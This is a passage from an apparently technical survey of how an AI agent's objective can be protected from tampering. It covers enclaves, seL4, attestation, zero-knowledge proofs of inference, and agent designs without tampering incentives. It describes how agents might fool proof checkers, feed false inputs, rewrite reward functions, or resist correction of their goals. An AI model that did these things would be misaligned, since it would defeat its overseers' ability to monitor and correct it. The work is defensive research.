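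In that case, something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker, changed what the program did. O has relative integrity if, for every such pair of runs, V also has runs that start from corresponding states and have the sequences *TE*(τ₁) and *TE*(τ₂).

In one of Dongol's examples, an enclave looks up a key in a table, and code outside the enclave suggests where to look. Relative integrity holds if the enclave checks the suggestion and does its own search when the suggestion is wrong, because every answer is then one that the reference would give. If the enclave uses the suggestion unchecked, the host can make it return the wrong entry, and relative integrity fails.

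Suppose the greenhouse program's chooser and scoring function are in an enclave, its predictor is outside, and the thermometer is a trusted input that reads 14. The program heats the greenhouse if the predictor is accurate, but opens the vent if the predictor is the false one described earlier. The reference program always heats at 14 degrees, so the divided program fails the test. Moving the predictor into the enclave would fix this.

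Now suppose the host also supplies the thermometer reading, so the reading is no longer a trusted input. The host can make even the reference program open the vent by reporting 25 degrees, because the correct predictions from that reading are 30 for heating, 24 for waiting and 20 for the vent. The divided program now passes even with its false predictor. Dongol acknowledges this limit, saying that an attack that works equally well against the reference does not count, because the weakness is in the reference.

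The proofs also leave out side channels, the indirect signs, such as timing, from which one program can infer what another is doing. Enclaves have been vulnerable there, and in two other ways:

- **Code reuse.** An enclave's memory protection does not remove bugs from the code inside. Researchers have used such bugs to run return-oriented programs within SGX enclaves, which gives an attacker the enclave's own authority.
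- **Shared hardware.** An enclave shares caches and other parts of the processor with untrusted programs. Attacks of this class, such as Foreshadow in 2018, have recovered enclaves' secrets, including the keys they use for attestation, which is signed evidence of what code a machine is running.
- **Physical access.** In 2025, the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks used inexpensive devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. They defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors, and some of them recovered attestation keys.

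Leaking an objective does less harm than leaking a secret key, because a scoring formula can still work when it is public. Hidden test answers and attestation keys are exceptions. Anyone with an attestation key can pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave and have it return any score they want. The physical attacks require someone at the machine, so an agent that acts only through software would have to get a person to carry them out.

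### What the seL4 proofs establish

Most of the boundaries in the table fail Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism completely. The small kernel seL4 is the best-known exception. According to the seL4 project, machine-checked proofs show that its C code behaves exactly as specified. On some processors, further proofs show that the compiled machine code matches the C code.

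The security proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change data without authorisation, interfere with other programs' access to resources, or learn information that it has no permission to receive. These guarantees hold only if the system's builder sets the permissions correctly. The integrity theorem, for instance, applies only if isolated components have no write access to each other. If the builder mistakenly gave the agent write access to the scoring function's memory, the kernel would allow the agent to change it. The seL4 project offers a verified start-up program that sets permissions from a written description, but a person still has to make sure the description is correct.

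seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel correctly and leave it in a consistent state.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct. This code includes the management of caches.
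- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that it does not, because it omits timing.

This list is also a good guide to where faults occur. The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and assumptions about the hardware.

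According to abstracts from the seL4 (2025) summit, the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of the seL4 kernel rose from 13 to 90 per cent in a year. By the seL4 (2026) summit, developers had extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors and were testing the kernel inside virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts. Work continues on time protection, which aims to stop programs from learning about each other through the timing of shared hardware. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, contrasts time protection with the memory protection that operating systems usually provide.

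Amazon has brought verified isolation to a large commercial cloud. Saidi (2026), in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines, including access by the rest of Amazon's hypervisor. It became generally available in June 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. The integrity result, as defined in the PLDI tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, is that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. The proofs and their underlying models total about 330,000 lines. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct.

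### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. He, Li and colleagues put the original seL4 effort at about 20 person-years, with over 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), they trained small language models to suggest one proof step at a time, while conventional tools repaired faulty steps and discarded hopeless ones. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark on which an earlier project had proved less than 10 per cent. People had already written the theorem statements, so the system only had to find the proofs.

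In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying method, and uncovered 11 bugs. It produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, which the researchers did not have to read because a proof checker verified them. The researchers designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

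The xv6 proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume, including start-up code, assembly code and devices that write directly to memory. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It is weaker than the seL4 proofs in some ways, since it does not show that one program cannot obtain information from another. It also shows only that the system never produces a wrong output, not that it produces any, so a kernel could satisfy a theorem of this kind and never run the objective.

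If the agents that write the proofs are untrusted, the proof checker becomes part of the objective, and the agents have reasons to get around it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) assumes that an agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial, insert an unproved assumption, edit the tests or report a success that no check supports. Its designers rely on a small proof checker and human review of the specifications. They admit that some of their tools run under the agents' own account. These tools stopped the attacks the designers tried, but an agent could deliberately disable them.

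### Truthful inputs and a caller that uses the score

AI may soon make it affordable to verify the boundary around any objective worth protecting. But Saltzer and Schroeder warn that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, can lead people to trust the rest of the system too much. For example, a scoring function on its own verified computer still returns 0 when a false predictor elsewhere in the system sends it 20.

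A scorer can check some inputs without trusting their source. The checker in *OEIS Open* can accept a mathematical proof from an untrusted agent because it needs only the proof and its own copy of the question. A reported temperature can't be checked this way, but the designer can wire a thermometer directly to the scoring computer. A score computed after the agent acts will then use a real reading, though someone could still distort it by warming the thermometer. No sensor can read the temperature that would follow from an action the agent has not yet taken, so a planning agent's objective still depends on the predictor.

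The scoring computer also cannot control how its score is used. A designer could move the chooser and the heater switch onto that computer, so that it compares the scores and operates the heater itself, while the agent only supplies predictions. The agent could then no longer ignore the score when using that heater. If the agent could also switch on a second heater, it could use that one without sending the scoring computer anything.

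## Checking afterwards that the objective was called correctly

CFI and isolation are meant to stop a wrong call before it happens. A designer who cannot prevent a wrong call may still be able to detect one afterwards. Several methods let the program run, collect evidence of what it did, and send that evidence to another party to check. The machine that runs the program is called the prover, and the party that checks the evidence is called the verifier. According to *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), CFI detects violations on the machine itself, while these methods are meant to convince a remote verifier.

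### Ordinary attestation

Attestation is signed evidence, checked by another party, of what code a machine holds or has run. Ordinary attestation covers only the code the machine holds. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, describe the usual exchange. The verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, to the prover, the machine being checked. A trusted part of the prover computes a short fingerprint from the challenge and the contents of program memory, using a secret key that no other software can read. The verifier compares the fingerprint with the value it expects. Because the challenge is new each time, the prover cannot reuse an old fingerprint.

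For the greenhouse controller, a valid report would show that the chooser, the predictor and the scoring function were all in memory and unaltered, but not that any of them had run. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, point out further gaps. The code may have started without finishing, or the machine may have run something else and restored the approved code just before the check. The report also doesn't link the code to any particular output, and it doesn't detect code reuse, which leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

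### A running hash of the path

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, extended attestation from the code to the path that a program takes through it, which is now called control-flow attestation. Their tool rewrites the program so that every branch, call and return first reports to a measurement engine. In the prototype, this engine ran in the protected "secure world" of an Arm processor. It keeps a single value and updates it after each block of code:

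*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *N*ᵢ)

Here *N*ᵢ identifies the block, *h*₀ is 0, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which in practice never gives the same result for two different inputs. The final value therefore depends on every block and the order of the blocks. The engine signs this value together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier has already computed the values that permitted paths produce, and checks whether the reported value is among them.

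Suppose each part of the greenhouse program is one block. The table compares a normal run that ends in heating with the run in which somebody has overwritten the second return address.

| Step | Permitted path | Forbidden path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor reader: *h*₁ = H(0, read) | Same |
| 2 | Predictor: *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, predict) | Same |
| 3 | Scoring function: *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, score) | Same |
| 4 | Predictor: *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, predict) | Same |
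| 5 | Scoring function: *h*₅ = H(*h*₄, score) | Same |
| 6 | Comparison: *h*₆ = H(*h*₅, compare) | Heater on: H(*h*₅, heat) |
| 7 | Heater on: *h*₇ = H(*h*₆, heat) | |

The verifier's list has two entries, *h*₇ for heating and H(*h*₆, wait) for waiting. The forbidden run produces neither, so the verifier detects that something went wrong even though no code changed.

Abera and colleagues tried this on the 13,000-instruction control program of an open-source syringe pump. They wrote three attacks. The first chained together fragments of existing code to move the syringe without a request, which produced an unknown hash. The second was a data-only attack that changed the stored amount of fluid. The program stayed on a permitted path, but the report also included how many times each loop had run, which revealed how much fluid the pump had dispensed. The third made the program register a key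 press that never happened. The loop counts showed which key, so a verifier who knew that nobody had touched the keypad could tell that something was wrong.

The second and third attacks show an advantage over CFI, because the verifier can identify which permitted path the program took and compare it with other information. If an intruder changes the greenhouse's stored temperature from 14 to 25, the program waits, and the hash of that path is on the list, but a verifier with its own thermometer would have reason to be suspicious.

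Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed two millilitres. At typical medical flow rates, either dose takes about an hour, so the delay was 0.03 to 0.13 per cent of the running time. A program that makes thousands of decisions a second does not have that much time to spare for attestation.

### Loops and large programs

A loop that runs ten times produces a different hash from one that runs eleven times, so a simple running hash would require a separate entry for every possible count. C-FLAT instead treats each loop as a separate small program. It hashes each pass separately, counts how often each distinct pass occurred, and attaches the counts to the report. For the syringe pump, this kept reports to at most about 1,500 bytes.

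Branches cause a similar problem that has no such remedy. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row allow more than a million paths. Abera and colleagues acknowledge that exploring every path through a general program is an open problem, and restricted C-FLAT to simple embedded software. Caulfield and colleagues add that an unknown hash shows only that the path was invalid. To find out what went wrong, the verifier would have to guess the path and recompute its hash, and there are even more invalid paths than valid ones.

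Newer systems often send a full log of the path. The verifier can then follow the path through the control-flow graph one transfer at a time, keep its own shadow stack, and identify the exact return that went to the wrong address, but the record is much larger. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) found that the slowdown depends on how many transfers the program makes. It was greatest for programs such as CPython (the standard Python interpreter) and the chess engine Stockfish, and small for numerical code that spends its time in simple loops.

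*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to programs that run partly on a graphics processor, as most AI models do. It describes a robot that carries several approved models. An attacker makes the robot run the wrong model instead of its obstacle detector, and that model reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. Both processors stay within their control-flow graphs, so separate logs would look normal. WarpGuard also records which code each call launches on the graphics processor, and the verifier compares this record with a list specific to that call. In the prototype, a person had to make the comparison. The same kind of list could reveal that a call meant for one reward model had run another.

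Eight AI models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard logged only the start of each function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it logged every block. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. The log is stored in memory that a compromised program on the graphics processor might be able to overwrite before anyone reads it.

### Proofs of execution

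Often a verifier needs only evidence that a given piece of code ran from start to finish and produced a given output, rather than the whole execution path. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call this evidence a proof of execution. Their design, later renamed APEX, is for very small processors like those in smoke alarms.

The verifier names a region of memory for the code, another for its output, and a fresh challenge. A small hardware module then watches the processor and controls one bit, called EXEC, that no software can write. The module sets EXEC to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of the code. It sets it back to 0 if any of these things happens:

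- an interrupt occurs, or control leaves the code before its last instruction;
- a device uses direct access to memory while the code is running;
- anything alters the code or the challenge before the final report, or anything except the code itself alters the output.

Ordinary attestation then covers the code, the output, the challenge and EXEC together. If EXEC is 1, the output came from one complete, uninterrupted run of that code after the verifier asked for it.

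The module added about 12 per cent to the processor's logic and 2 per cent to its registers, and did not slow the program. Producing the report took about 0.9 seconds for 8 kilobytes of memory. The smallest hardware for control-flow attestation would have nearly doubled the same processor's logic. An automatic checker confirmed that the module's design met its formal specification, which comes close to what Anderson wanted from a small mechanism. The ban on interruptions is awkward for devices that must respond to events at once. *PEARTS* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses proofs of execution for such real-time systems.

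The verifier needs no list of paths, but it also can't tell which path the code took. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX by itself gives no protection against control-flow attacks. If a bug in the greenhouse program let a crafted input overwrite the return address, the program could skip the comparison, turn on the heater and still run without interruption to its last instruction, so EXEC would stay at 1. *Tiny-CFA* addresses this by adding control-flow attestation on top of APEX.

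Proofs of execution can give inputs some protection, which the other methods usually can't. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire sensor whose code reads the temperature directly from the port to which the thermometer is wired. The port's address is part of the attested code, so malware cannot substitute a false reading. They say such sensors "cannot lie", but the sensors have the same limits as a thermometer wired to the scoring computer. Someone could warm the sensor, and it cannot verify a forecast.

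### Cryptographic proofs that a model ran

If the objective component is a neural network, such as a reward model or a language model that grades essays, it may run on a company's servers where nobody can install an APEX module. A zero-knowledge proof can still show that a specific model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that such a proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, whereas an enclave requires trust in the chip manufacturer.

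The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. The verifier must check that this commitment matches the announced model, because otherwise a valid proof could be about the wrong model. *NanoZK* (2026) makes this step explicit. The prover then expresses the model's calculation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them.

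Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. Xia and colleagues describe sumcheck, a technique that tests a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in only *n* exchanges. In each exchange, the prover must answer an unpredictable challenge with a simple polynomial, and a false claim will almost certainly fail at some point. For operations that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

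Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. AI chips are fast because they use numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value in the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters, where proving one run took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report a proving time of 803 seconds for a single pass over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

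Proving generated text used to take far longer, because each new token needed another pass and so another proof. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens this way would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. Xia and colleagues list one that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on small models, and another, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take less than 40 seconds. Xia and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different hardware and security levels.

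Checks that take less computation provide less certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* shows the verifier only some of the network's internal values. The prover commits to its calculation in about 6 milliseconds and the verifier checks the opened values in about 12, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about how neural networks behave.

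Whoever calls a reward model normally chooses its inputs, and proving that the reward model ran correctly doesn't change that. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a partial exception. It certifies that a trained model reaches a claimed score on an objective, and Xia and colleagues report that an auditor chooses the test inputs. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and checking took less than half a second. The model's developer cannot pick examples that favor the model, but the certificate covers only the examples the auditor chose.

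### The five failures

A fixed objective can fail if its caller never runs it, gives it false inputs, ignores its output, is replaced, or builds a successor without it. The table shows which of these failures each kind of evidence can reveal.

| Failure | Ordinary attestation | Control-flow attestation | Proof of execution | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective never runs | No | Yes, if the log covers the action | Yes, if every action needs a proof | Yes, if every action needs a proof |
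| False inputs | No | Only if they lead to a suspicious path | Only if the proven code reads the sensor itself | Only if the verifier knows or chooses the inputs |
| Output ignored | No | Only if the path changes | Only if the proven code also takes the action | Only if the proof also covers the action |
| Caller replaced | Yes, if it covers the caller | Yes, together with ordinary attestation | Yes, if it covers the caller | Only if the proof covers the caller |
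| Successor without the objective | No | No | No | No |

Control-flow attestation has to be used with ordinary attestation because C-FLAT identifies blocks of code by their addresses. A chooser with its comparison reversed could pass through the same addresses in the same order and produce the same hash. Ordinary attestation would detect the altered instruction.

The entries for false inputs are the most discouraging, because a proof of a correct run is just as valid for a fabricated forecast as for a genuine one. Some systems add the program's input data to the log, so the verifier can see what number arrived but not whether it was true. None of the methods can reveal a successor on another computer, since all the evidence is about the first computer.

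The condition that every action needs a proof applies to the whole system. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, checks whether each step was authorised and whether lasting changes correspond to permitted actions, rather than whether the final output looks right. In the greenhouse, somebody would have to compare the proofs with the heater's own record of when it was on, because they could notice a missing proof only if they knew there should have been one.

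### Who checks, and against what

Evidence offers no protection if the agent controls the verifier, because the agent can then approve its own reports. Even an independent verifier may receive no report. Ammar and colleagues distinguish attestation, in which a compromised machine can send no report, from run-time auditing, which guarantees that the evidence arrives. A missing report is tolerable if the verifier treats it as a failure and can withhold something the agent's side needs.

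The timing of the check matters just as much. C-FLAT reports after the attested code has finished, by which time the syringe pump may have given the wrong dose. Lindenmeier and colleagues have in mind a separate safety monitor that can slow or halt the robot before an unsafe command reaches its motors. *HPCCFA* (2026) similarly pairs detection with a way to keep a compromised enclave from leaking data. Keeping the greenhouse's heater off until the verifier had approved the evidence would turn detection into prevention. A check that takes milliseconds could work like this, but a proof that takes 13 minutes is too slow for an agent comparing many plans. Such a proof would be more practical for a grade or a training reward, because those can be delayed.

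The verifier also needs a description of a correct run. C-FLAT's verifier analyses the program once, in advance, to find its valid execution paths, and WarpGuard excludes programs that modify themselves or generate code as they run. Proofs of execution and cryptographic proofs don't need a list of paths, but the verifier still needs a record of the expected code or model. That record is easy to keep for a fixed objective component but hard to keep for its callers, because an agent may rewrite them every day.

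As with a fixed control-flow graph, there are then two options. The verifier can reject every unlisted hash, which blocks the chooser that always heats but also useful changes such as the roof vent. Alternatively, someone other than the agent can analyse each new program and update the list.

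## Designing agents with no incentive to tamper

Barriers and checks defend against an agent that might tamper. Another approach is to build an agent that would do worse by its own standards if it tampered, so it has no reason to look for a way round the barrier. For example, the greenhouse controller would reject the false predictor if it judged that edit with its current scoring function and honest predictor, because the edit would lower its score from −1 to −11.

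### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. It starts with two routines. One interacts with the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function. In the paper's main example, utility is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

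The search produces candidate programs, each with an attempted proof. The machine switches to a candidate only when it has proved that

*u*(switch to the candidate now) > *u*(keep running the present code)

where *u* is the present utility function. The present code would go on searching, so the right-hand side already allows for any better candidate it might find later. If the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one.

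The machine can replace its proof searcher, its axioms and even its utility function in this way, but it must first prove that a new utility function is better according to the old one. A function that gave every outcome the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a machine that adopted it would stop pursuing what the old function rewards.

The demand for proof also rules out many good edits. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. With limited time, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after this design, relies on benchmark tests instead of proofs. A proof also doesn't ensure that the utility function is wise. Schmidhuber notes that if a machine gets the most utility by endlessly repeating one "pleasure center-activating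 action", it may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) drop the proof search and ask which agents would choose to change their own goals. Their model gives the agent more power than a real one is likely to have by letting it choose, at every step, both an action in the world and its next utility function. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

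They compare three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts its later actions as if the change would not affect them.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its current function, but predicts correctly that a changed agent will act differently.

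Suppose the greenhouse controller, at 14 degrees, can replace its scoring function with one that returns 0, the best possible score, for every temperature. The chooser heats only if heating scores higher than waiting. With the new function, heating and waiting both score 0, so the chooser would wait, and the temperature would fall to 13.

| Agent | Expected score if it accepts | Expected score if it refuses | Choice |
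|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 | −1 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Realistic | −7 | −1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent is the most dangerous. Once it has rewritten its objective to give itself a perfect score, it may act only to survive and keep that score, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises the reward received at each step, creates an incentive to make this change. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself but may do so by accident, as a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock.

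Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy (its rule for choosing actions) is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard's earlier proof assumed an agent that changed itself only for a strict gain, and they point out that his result would hold even for an ignorant agent. Their proof improves on his by covering every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, and it does not require the utility function to penalise self-modification.

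The realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. If the designers want to correct its utility function, it will resist. If they want it to keep learning what they value, it may modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each action would modify it, which is a strong assumption for a program that edits thousands of lines of code.

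### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning under the name current-reward-function optimisation. They write the reward in state *S* as *R*(*S*; Θ), where Θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward function. The parameters may change over time, so Θ_t denotes their values at step *t*. A standard agent choosing an action at step *k* tries to maximise

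Σ *R*(*S*_t; Θ_t)

where the sum runs over all later steps *t*. It can raise this total by improving the future states or by changing the future parameters. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

Σ *R*(*S*_t; Θ_k)

which scores every future state with the parameters in force when the agent chooses. Those parameters are already fixed by then, so no action can affect them.

Their main example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

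Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular square. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function has this backwards. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both parameters. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all of them. The rewards per step are then:

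| In the goal area | Initial function (rock +1, diamond −1) | Intended function (rock −1, diamond +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rocks and the diamond | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. A current-reward-function agent scores plans with the initial function, so that plan gets only 1. Collecting just the rocks gets 2, so the agent gains nothing by tampering.

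If an agent's initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks when the user wants diamonds, whether the user gets to correct it depends on how the agent plans. One version takes into account that a corrected agent would pursue diamonds, which the initial function rates as a bad result, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other version plans as if it will keep pursuing its present goal whatever happens to the reward function's parameters. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The designer therefore has to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from both accidents and the user, and one that accepts corrections but has no incentive to prevent accidental changes.

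These results assume that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the agent's goals, for example, the agent might change its goals to persuade those people to cooperate with it. The results also assume that the function scores states of the world and not its own future parameters. The version that considers the effect of corrections further assumes that changes to the function reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might tamper just to learn from the user's reaction.

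In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a similar grid where movable words describe the reward. A standard agent quickly learned to push the words to get rewarded for collecting rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The current-reward-function agent left the words alone. It earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

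Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward function. Such an agent wants more informative feedback, so it would visit a trustworthy user as soon as possible. But the designer must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there may lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction. The agent might also seek information by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user.

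### A separate remedy for false inputs

Keeping the current reward function does not stop an agent from feeding it false inputs, because a fake diamond taped over the camera lens scores as well as a real one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has the same limitation. It shows that the realistic chess agent will not alter its utility function, but the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

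One possible remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world with the fake diamonds, the reward function could give reward only if the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops, which is the shortest way to deliver the real diamond. This works but is pointless, because a designer who already knows the right actions could simply program them.

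The more practical remedy is Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent must judge plans with its current predictive model. In the greenhouse example, the accurate predictor already in use would then evaluate the plan to install a false one. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models if it also plans as though its current model will stay in use.

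For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether the task is done. The diamond example meets the second condition because the agent sees the real diamonds before it can add any fakes and can later clear its view. The agent's current beliefs are also only as accurate as its current predictor. If an intruder has already installed the false predictor, the agent will use it to judge any proposal to repair it.

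### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions, drawn independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training uses the rating to make the query more or less likely in future. The supervisor rates the query's overall consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the next rating, not a long series of them.

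Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent just took, so the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and the extra 10 goes to whichever action it asked about. If it presses the button half the time, ratings average 6 for working and 5 for pressing. The bonus raises both averages equally, so working stays ahead by 1 however large the bonus is.

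The general proof follows the same reasoning. After each step, training changes the policy's parameters θ by

α · (δ + *c*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

where α is the step size, δ the true rating, *c* the corruption, and π(*k* | *s*) the probability of query *k* in state *s*. The corruption depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. Its average contribution is therefore the average of *c* times the average of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*), and the second of these is always zero. On average, training proceeds as if nobody had tampered.

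Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well. The ratings came from a program that ignored tampering, so the agents did not depend on a supervisor who could recognise it.

The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the query is, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic forms of corruption do not meet this condition. The false greenhouse predictor doesn't meet it, because it falsely predicts a good outcome for opening the vent and bad outcomes for everything else. Some restriction on the corruption is unavoidable, because if tampering can replace every rating with the same constant, no method can learn from the ratings. The method also needs a supervisor who understands the long-term effects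 of an action well enough to rate it immediately.

### Modification-considering value learning

Most of this work was theoretical until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) built current-utility judgement into standard learning algorithms. These algorithms store each experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and learn from the stored collection. With the new method, the agent treats each experience as a possible change to its values and decides whether to store it.

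The decision has three steps. First, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of steps. Second, it simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present estimate of long-term reward:

*G* = Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*_t, *a*_t) + γⁿ *Q*(*s*_n, *a*_n)

The sum covers the first *n* steps, *R* is a learned model of the reward, *Q* is a learned estimate of the reward after those steps, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Third, the program stores the experience unless doing so would lower the score. To save time, it runs this test only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction.

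Opryshko and colleagues tested a new method in four grid worlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and on three simulated robots. In one grid world, an agent moves a box by stepping on arrows and should push it upwards. One square gives a false bonus of 5, and the agent collects the most reward by stepping on it repeatedly, which pushes the box down. In one of the robot tasks, an arm that should reach for a target gets a one-time false bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. The standard learners exploited the false rewards. The new method avoided this and performed about as well in all seven tasks as a learner trained on the true reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

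The method needs some initial experience without exploits. Without it, the agent in the box environment did no better than a standard learner, while 300 steps of safe practice were enough in every run. Much of the protection may come from this early data, because an agent that kept its initial reward model and stored everything also matched the ideal learner in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, errors in that model led to bad results. The method's test on new experiences prevented those results.

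The method needs a separate remedy for false inputs. In a task about watering tomatoes, where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, it worked only when the researchers supplied a simulator that tracked the true state of the plants. The method also cannot correct an agent that already values the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the initial reward model had learned to reward collecting bonuses, the test would not reject experiences that led to circling.

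Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated scores are always within ε of the true ones, the method will reject any experience that would reduce true performance by more than 2ε, although ε is not guaranteed to be small.

### The reward and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from rewards has a more basic problem. When people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

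In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses the example of a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better, because nobody has a clear way to turn that instruction into a program that selects actions.

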